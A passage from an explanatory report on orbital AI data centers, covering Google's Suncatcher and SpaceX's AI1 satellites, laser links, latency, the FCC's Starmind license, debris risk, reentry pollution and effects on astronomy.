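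Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested the idea on a laboratory bench with off-the-shelf parts, sending 800 gigabits per second each way through a short stretch of open air. That is eight times the speed of a Starlink laser but only a twelfth of what the design needs. Neither end was moving, whereas two satellites would have to keep their beams on target as they drift relative to each other. At 5 kilometers, the aim must be accurate to about a millionth of a radian, or 5 millimeters at the far end. Commercial satellite lasers already point that accurately over much greater distances.

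The example formation has 81 satellites within a kilometer of a central one, about 650 kilometers above the Earth. Their orbits differ slightly but all take the same time, so the group stays together with little use of thrusters. The distance between neighbors varies between about 100 and 200 meters. According to a simplified calculation, a satellite at the edge would need to correct its speed by less than 3 meters per second a year to counter the pull of the Earth's bulge. No constellation has flown in such a tight formation.

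Satellites as big as AI1 would make the formation crowded. AI1 would span 70 meters, so two with their centers 100 meters apart could have only 30 meters between the tips of their panels. Google could use smaller satellites, or it could space them farther apart, since a single beam has enough light at much greater distances.

A formation of 81 rack-class satellites would use only about 8 megawatts. Van Berkel reports that training one of the largest models takes tens of megawatts for several months, and that the power needed more than doubles each year. A gigawatt formation with the same spacing would have 8,000 to 10,000 satellites and be about 20 kilometers across.

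Google is nearly alone in planning links fast enough for satellites to share large jobs, according to *Перший супутник для центру обробки даних Google працює онлайн і пише вірші* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. SpaceX plans about a terabit per second for each AI1 satellite, or about 14 gigabits per chip. That is plenty for sending answers to users but far too little to train a large model across a fleet in the usual way.

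### Delay and data capacity to the ground

Light takes 2 milliseconds to travel the 600 kilometers from AI1's planned orbit to the ground. But a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit passes overhead only around sunrise or sunset. For someone at the equator at noon, the nearest one is about a quarter of the way around the world, so other satellites have to relay the request. Signal travel there and back would take about 80 milliseconds, plus any delays at the relays.

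Few chatbot users would notice the delay in reaching a satellite, because chatbots often take longer than that to produce their first word. The delay would matter just as little for summarizing documents, writing code and generating images. An AI agent that made 200 consecutive lookups on the ground would lose about 16 seconds, which hardly matters in a job that takes an hour. High-speed trading and control of fast-moving robots would have to stay on the ground.

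Text also needs very little bandwidth. A satellite generating a million tokens a second would need to send down about 32 megabits per second, less than many home internet connections can carry. A gigawatt fleet of 7,000 such satellites would send about 220 gigabits per second in total. NASA's TBIRD experiment reached 200 gigabits per second with one laser link from low orbit to the ground in 2023, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues.

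Long documents and video would add much more traffic, and ground stations could limit how much of it gets through. As *AI Infrastructure in Space* explains, adding satellites increases capacity between satellites but not to the ground. Capacity to the ground depends on the number of ground stations, the radio frequencies available and how long each satellite stays in view. Clouds can also block laser links to the ground. Orbit is a poor place to analyze footage from thousands of security cameras on the ground, because the satellites would have to receive all of it first.

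Training on text in orbit is difficult for reasons other than the ground links. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes, which a link as fast as TBIRD's could send up in 40 minutes of contact. Video is harder, because a petabyte would take 11 hours of contact and a satellite is in view of any one station for only minutes at a time.

*Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes dividing the work between two kinds of constellation. Satellites spread around the world would run services close to users and carry data for the rest of the system. Satellites flying in formation in dawn-dusk orbits would do the heavy computing. SpaceX could build something similar by connecting AI1s to Starlink, though without the tight formation.

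### What has flown

Satellites ran small AI programs years before anyone put a data-center chip in orbit. The European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1, launched in 2020, used an AI program to discard cloudy pictures before sending the rest to the ground.

In November 2025, Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100, the first data-center-class graphics chip to operate in space. About a month later, the startup used it to run Google's Gemma language model and to train a small model, nanoGPT, on the works of Shakespeare, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026). An H100 uses at most about 700 watts.

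Starcloud's training run is weak evidence that companies can train large models in orbit. The Shakespeare exercise, in its standard form, trains a model with about 10 million parameters in a few minutes on one chip, so it doesn't test links between satellites. Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* reasonably argues that the real milestone was operating the chip. Starcloud's published plans go from small satellites like this one to gigawatt data centers.

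In China, the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of their Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025. The builders say each satellite can perform up to 744 trillion operations per second and that lasers link the satellites at up to 100 gigabits per second. Each satellite therefore has less computing power than a single H100. The builders plan 2,800 satellites, mainly to process data collected in space.

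Chinese researchers have also published results from two university satellites, BUPT-1 and BUPT-2, in *AI Infrastructure in Space*. Heat and available energy limited how much BUPT-1's ordinary commercial computers could do. On BUPT-2, the researchers tested a system for updating software in orbit, which cut the average transmission time by 57 percent and delivered every update correctly. When they ran a model that works with both images and text, heat interrupted it, so the software had to save and recover unfinished work. An operator of much larger satellites would need similar software whenever a radiator couldn't remove heat fast enough.

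Google's first Suncatcher satellite launched on 1 October 2026 on a SpaceX Falcon 9 from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. Google built it with Planet, a company that photographs the Earth from orbit (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). The satellite carries four of Google's AI chips, called TPUs.

After about three weeks of checks, engineers asked the Gemma 4 model on the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite for a haiku from the point of view of a TPU orbiting Earth. The poem came back as the satellite passed over Svalbard, Norway. Google announced it on 30 October as the first AI response from a data-center-class TPU in orbit (Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). The engineers then asked for limericks and for reports on the satellite's systems.

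*Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the satellite generates at most a kilowatt, which limits it to running one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes. 凤凰网 attributes the 20-minute limit to heat instead. A member of the Gemma team said that the model ran on stored solar energy, which fits the power explanation, although both limits could apply. Google can learn a lot about radiation from such short runs, but they don't show that a satellite can run its chips around the clock.

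| Satellite | Launch | AI chips | Power | Number needed for a gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-1 | November 2025 | 1 Nvidia H100 | Up to 0.7 kW for the chip | 1.4 million |
| First Suncatcher satellite | 1 October 2026 | 4 TPUs, used one at a time | Up to 1 kW in total | 1 million |
| AI1 | Late 2027, planned | 72 Nvidia chips | 120 to 175 kW on average, depending on the version | 5,700 to 8,300 |
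| Google's rack-class satellites | Early 2029, planned | TPUs | About 100 kW, if similar to an ordinary rack | 10,000 |

AI1 would sustain at least 120 times the Suncatcher satellite's maximum power. Going from one AI1 to a gigawatt is a far larger increase, but for inference it mostly means building and launching thousands of the same satellite. For training, the satellites would also have to work as one computer, and Google and Starcloud haven't yet tried that with even two satellites in their published tests.

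### The next tests

Google plans to launch two satellites in 2027, with more power than its first and a laser link between them. It originally meant to link two satellites on its first mission. Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* described two prototypes launching by early 2027, and Planet said they would fly in tandem with high-bandwidth links. Google instead flew one satellite early and left the link for the next launch.

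If the two satellites can hold a link of several terabits per second while sharing a training job, Google's design will look much more realistic. A link of 800 gigabits per second would only match the bench result, though in much harder conditions. A test with two satellites also can't show whether dozens could fly safely in formation or keep a network of lasers aligned.

SpaceX expects to launch its first satellite with Nvidia chips in the last three months of 2027. It has years of experience with satellites that produce tens of kilowatts, but it has not yet flown a rack of AI chips on one. Google has run its own AI chips in orbit, but on only a kilowatt of power. SpaceX's AI1 could therefore demonstrate inference on the scale of a full rack more than a year before Google does.

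Google's rack-class satellites would fly on New Glenn in the first quarter of 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026). In *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* (Beals, 2026), Google calls the flight Suncatcher's first heavy-lift launch. If each satellite uses 100 kilowatts and has the mass per kilowatt that Turyshev expects, a full New Glenn could carry 7 to 13 of them, or about a megawatt in total. At AI1's claimed weight, the rocket could lift about 30, if they fit.

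Google's schedule is a useful comparison for Musk's because Google has published more test results than any other company planning large orbital data centers. It expects to fly its first rack-class satellites in 2029, the year after Musk wants a large-scale deployment. Google might move faster if it owned a rocket company, but it plans to test its chips and then its laser links before it builds satellites of that size. SpaceX plans to go from its first AI1 satellite to a large fleet within about a year.

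## Permission, crowded orbits and the night sky

On 25 November 2026 the FCC gave SpaceX a license for Starmind, the whole fleet of up to one million satellites that Musk wants. Regulators are therefore very unlikely to hold up SpaceX's first computing satellite. They could still hold up a large fleet, because it would crowd a narrow set of orbits, pollute the upper atmosphere and spoil many telescope images.

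### What the FCC approved

SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January. According to the FCC's public notice, the company described Starmind as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that uses all the energy of its star. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the FCC's order, DA-26-1273, lets SpaceX use six combinations of altitude and orbital tilt. The orbits are between 500 and 1,002 kilometers up, and the satellites would be 70 to 75 meters long, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026).

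Most of the conditions concern radio. SpaceX plans to send nearly all its data by laser. It may use two bands of radio frequencies only to track and command satellites, as a backup or in an emergency, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. It must accept interference from other operators and stop transmitting at once if it causes harmful interference itself. SpaceX must also report twice a year how many satellites it has launched and taken out of service, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026).

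The objectors included two competing satellite operators, Amazon Leo and Viasat, as well as the American Astronomical Society. The Secure World Foundation, which works to keep space usable, asked for a "robust technical review" of all such constellations, covering launches, re-entries and the night sky as well as radio.

Operators normally steer old satellites down to burn up in the atmosphere. SpaceX wants an exemption so it can dispose of some of its satellites another way, but the FCC put off that decision. The usual alternative is to push a satellite into a higher, emptier orbit.

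### Deadlines that aren't forecasts

SpaceX has to meet four deadlines. The last column assumes 120 kilowatts per satellite, the sustained power of AI1's June design.

| Deadline | Satellites required | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | 120 kilowatts |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 12 gigawatts |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 60 gigawatts |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 gigawatts |

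These are the latest dates the FCC will accept. It sets deadlines so that a company can't reserve frequencies for years while others want to use them. Musk wants to launch the first AI1 in late 2027, six years before the 2033 deadline, so that deadline isn't evidence that he expects a delay. The 2035 deadline also doesn't show that SpaceX can build 12 gigawatts by then.

SpaceX also has a generous schedule, with twelve years to launch half of its satellites and fourteen to launch them all, compared with the usual six and nine. Even so, it could easily miss these deadlines. If Garman is right that large orbital data centers won't be practical before 2036, SpaceX will miss the fourteen-year deadline. To meet it, the company might have to add 500,000 satellites in two years. At 50 satellites a flight, that would take 5,000 Starship flights a year, not counting replacements for worn-out satellites.

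An operator that missed a deadline could probably keep using the satellites it already had in orbit. Under the FCC's usual rules, it would lose permission only for the rest.

### Where the other applications stand

No other company has approval yet. Smith cites a Secure World list of nine companies that plan orbital data centers. Five of them are American and therefore need an FCC license.

The FCC accepted Blue Origin's application for Project Sunrise for review in April and has not ruled on it. The agency took 299 days to approve SpaceX's, and at that pace it would decide on Blue Origin's in mid-January 2027. But Blue Origin has asked to be exempt from all deadlines, and the FCC may not want to give it better terms than SpaceX got.

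Starcloud and Cowboy Space have also applied. Cowboy wants to fly 20,000 satellites under the name Stampede. Working from the company's sketch, Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026) calculate in *Rings in the Sky* that each Stampede satellite would have about 4,800 square meters of solar panels, eight times as much as AI1's June design.

The FCC can limit only part of the traffic in these orbits, because Chinese operators don't need American permission. Newsweek reports that China's state media said this year that the country plans to launch AI data centers over the next five years and to have an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030.

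### Everyone wants the same orbits

Only a narrow family of orbits provides constant sunlight. Boley and colleagues compiled the plans of three American companies from their filings.

| Constellation | Satellites in dawn-dusk orbits | Satellites in other orbits | Altitude, km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starmind | 598,720 | 599,400 | 550 to 1,002 |
| Project Sunrise | 51,600 | None | 500 to 1,800 |
| Stampede | 20,000 | None | 700 to 1,000 |

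SpaceX's figures for individual orbits add up to almost 1.2 million satellites, although its license caps the total at one million. About half would fly in orbits tilted roughly 30 degrees from the equator. Those satellites would spend up to a third of each orbit in Earth's shadow, so much of Starmind would lack the constant sunlight that Musk advertises.

The three companies' dawn-dusk satellites alone would number about 670,000. In mid-2026, all low orbits together held nearly 15,000 active satellites, according to Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026) in *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin*. They simulated Starmind from SpaceX's application, with 44 dawn-dusk rings of more than 11,000 satellites each. Satellites in a ring would be about 4 kilometers apart, and one would pass any given point every half second. Neighboring rings would differ in height by less than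 2 kilometers.

Satellites in the same ring all travel in the same direction at nearly the same speed, so they approach each other slowly, if at all. The danger comes from satellites in rings going the opposite way, because two that met would collide at about 15 kilometers per second. A dawn-dusk satellite can fly north over the places where the Sun is rising and south over those where it is setting, or the reverse. Boley and colleagues infer that Blue Origin will use both directions, at alternating heights so that the rings never cross, and they model Starmind in much the same way.

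This arrangement works as long as every satellite can steer. When one fails, the thin air at these heights slows it and it sinks through the rings below, including those whose satellites are coming toward it. Working satellites have to get out of its way. SpaceX has more practice at this than anyone. According to its half-yearly reports to the FCC, its Starlinks dodged possible collisions roughly 300,000 times in 2025, or about 820 times a day, somewhat less often than it told investors. It had fewer than 10,000 Starlinks in orbit. At the same rate per satellite, a million would dodge more than 80,000 times a day, in much denser traffic.

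Orbiting data centers would also have to survive debris that nobody can track. More than a million fragments between 1 and 10 centimeters across already circle in low orbit, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). A satellite in a polar orbit would hit a fragment from an equatorial orbit at about 10 kilometers per second, and at that speed a 100-gram piece carries as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. The paper warns of the Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which debris from one collision causes others.

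Its argument that data centers couldn't dodge debris is weaker, because it assumes spacecraft kilometers across. Starmind's satellites would be far easier to move, but a million of them would together be a huge target. SpaceX has told the FCC to expect a cross-section of about 800 square meters for each satellite, which would add up to 800 square kilometers, slightly more than the land area of New York City.

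### How rarely satellites would have to fail

A satellite that breaks down is a hazard, and not just a financial loss, if it can no longer steer itself to a safe end. The space lawyer Gregory Radisic told Newsweek that a constellation this big could strand thousands of dead satellites even if only a tiny fraction failed.

If each satellite lasts five years, SpaceX will have to retire 200,000 a year from a full Starmind. The number of dead satellites in orbit eventually settles at

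200,000 × (the share that can't be steered down) × (the years each one stays up).

| Share that can't be steered down | New dead satellites a year | In orbit at once, if each stays 5 years | If each stays 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 100 | 500 |

US government guidelines for large constellations set a goal of successfully disposing of at least 99 percent of satellites. For Starmind, a 99 percent success rate would leave 2,000 more dead satellites in orbit every year. To keep the number of dead satellites in orbit below 1,000, SpaceX would need a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 if they came down within five years, and 1 in 5,000 if they took 25.

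A compact satellite usually falls from 500 kilometers within a few years but can stay at 1,000 kilometers for centuries. AI1 would come down sooner because it is very light for its size, so air slows it more. SatNews (2026) reported that in January the FCC put off deciding on 14,988 Starlink satellites meant for orbits above 600 kilometers. Ten months later, the FCC approved Starmind for altitudes of up to 1,002 kilometers.

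An operator might be able to afford Turyshev's target of losing 1 to 3 percent of satellites a year, but that doesn't make the rate safe. A full Starmind would lose 10,000 to 30,000 satellites a year. To leave only 200 of them adrift, SpaceX would have to keep control of all but one in every 50 to 150 that failed. Each satellite would probably need a backup steering system that works when its main power and computers don't, which would add weight.

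### Burning up satellites and launching rockets

Retiring 200,000 satellites a year, each weighing 1.7 to 2.1 tons, would send 340,000 to 420,000 tons of material into the atmosphere annually. Meteoroids bring in about 16,000 tons a year, based on NASA's estimate of 44 tons a day. A full Starmind would therefore add more than 20 times as much material as meteoroids do, and that material would contain far more aluminum.

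Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles*, sampled the air from a high-flying aircraft and found aluminum and other metals from burned-up spacecraft in about a tenth of the larger sulfuric acid particles. Aluminum oxide can speed up reactions that destroy ozone, but researchers don't yet know how much damage a given amount would do. One gigawatt of AI1s would add about 2,900 tons a year, less than a fifth of what meteoroids bring. That is enough to study closely, though the full constellation would add far more.

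Launches pollute too. The Innovation for Cool Earth Forum estimates that serving 10 percent of projected AI demand in 2030 from orbit would take at least 700 Starship-size launches a year, nearly five times the 145 Starship flights that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved. The forum wants companies to delay large deployments.

Carbon dioxide from launches is a weak reason to wait. Each Starship burns roughly 1,000 tons of methane, which makes at most about 2,700 tons of carbon dioxide, so 700 flights would release up to 1.9 million tons. Launching a gigawatt of AI1s would take 143 flights and release up to about 390,000 tons. A gas plant that powered a gigawatt data center for five years would release about 17 million tons. Even with the heavier satellites Turyshev expects, the launches would release less than a tenth as much as the gas plant. This comparison leaves out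 the pollution from making the rockets and satellites.

Soot is more worrying because rockets leave it in the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out and it can stay for years. Starship's methane burns more cleanly than Falcon 9's kerosene, but nobody has experience with hundreds of Starship flights a year. The forum's case for delay is therefore strongest for the effects that scientists understand least, since smaller fleets would give them time to measure those effects.

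### Streaks across telescope images

Dawn-dusk satellites are especially bad for astronomy because they are almost always sunlit, while most low satellites spend much of the night in the Earth's shadow. Boley and colleagues calculate that a ring of dawn-dusk satellites would sweep across the sky twice a day, with the worst effects in winter. Near the poles, the ring would be overhead all day. People could see more satellites than stars at certain times of night.

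Jangid and colleagues estimated the effect on the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which photographs wide areas of sky in 30-second exposures. They matched the paths of 998,240 simulated satellites against a year of planned observations. At least one bright streak would appear in about 20 percent of the observatory's pointings on average over the year, and in up to 80 percent on the worst nights. Near twilight, the observatory would typically lose 5 to 10 percent of its pixels, and on moonless nights the sky would be more than ten times brighter. Building only a tenth of the constellation would still leave streaks throughout the year.

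Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where lower numbers are brighter and a difference of five means a factor of 100 in brightness. The naked eye can see to about magnitude 6. The International Astronomical Union recommends that satellites be fainter than magnitude 7 at 550 kilometers and about 7.6 at 1,000 kilometers. The simulated satellites typically reach magnitude 6, and glints off their panels reach 2 to 4.

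Those figures may be somewhat high for AI1. The simulation assumes 400-kilowatt satellites, which implies nearly 1,700 square meters of solar panels, while AI1's June design has about 600. Panels that small would make a satellite at most about one magnitude fainter, which is still slightly too bright. SpaceX has told the FCC that it may fly satellites of 1,500 square meters, so later versions could be close in size to the simulated ones.

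*Large or bright satellite constellations* (2026) finds that if a million satellites all met the magnitude 7 target, their scattered light would add only 0.1 to 0.2 percent to the brightness of a dark sky. But the paper says magnitude 7 may be optimistic for satellites with such large panels, and it treats diffuse light as a separate problem. Starlink satellites have become dimmer since the first launches but haven't reached the target. Boley and colleagues cite SpaceX's 2020 promise to aim for magnitude 7 and write that operators have since backed away from it as unrealistic.

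### What SpaceX and the FCC answer

SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), its formal reply to objectors in March, begins with the "surging demand" for AI computing. SpaceX's best practical answer is Starlink, which shows that the company can steer thousands of satellites automatically. Musk called Starmind a "great asset to America and the world" after the approval.

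According to Smith, the FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy are outside its jurisdiction. It did not find that the effects would be small. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" and argued that the FCC should consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can. The FAA reviews the environmental effects of launches but doesn't decide how bright a satellite may be.

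Opponents could sue, though they have lost a similar case. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's license for 7,500 Starlink satellites, rejecting complaints that the agency had skipped a required environmental review and ignored radio interference, according to Courthouse News' *DC Circuit upholds FCC approval of Gen2 Starlink satellite system*. SpaceX kept launching satellites during the case. Starmind is more than a hundred times larger, which gives opponents a better argument, but they could still lose.

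Other countries also have some influence. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the United States is responsible for what SpaceX does in orbit and must show "due regard" for other states' interests. Radisic thinks constellations this large may need new international rules, which usually take years to negotiate.

### One satellite or a large fleet

None of this is likely to delay the first AI1. SpaceX has its license and permission for enough Starship flights, and one more satellite makes almost no difference to orbital traffic, ozone or telescopes. Blue Origin still needs approval for Sunrise, but its rocket is a bigger obstacle.

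A first gigawatt in orbit would also be manageable. It would take about 5,700 to 8,300 AI1 satellites, fewer than SpaceX already flies for Starlink, although each would be far bigger and many would orbit higher. The FAA's limit on flights or a strict decision on satellite disposal could slow the buildout. By the time SpaceX had finished it, the twice-yearly reports would show how often the satellites fail.

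Crowding, pollution and damage to astronomy become serious at around 100,000 satellites, the number SpaceX needs by 2035. Regulators could then limit launches or require lower orbits, dimmer satellites and better steering. On Musk's schedule, they would have very little time to react. He wanted to be launching 100 gigawatts a year by the end of 2029. At AI1's sustained power, that is 570,000 to 830,000 satellites a year, depending on the version. SpaceX would then use up its license for a million satellites in less than two years and have to ask the FCC for more.
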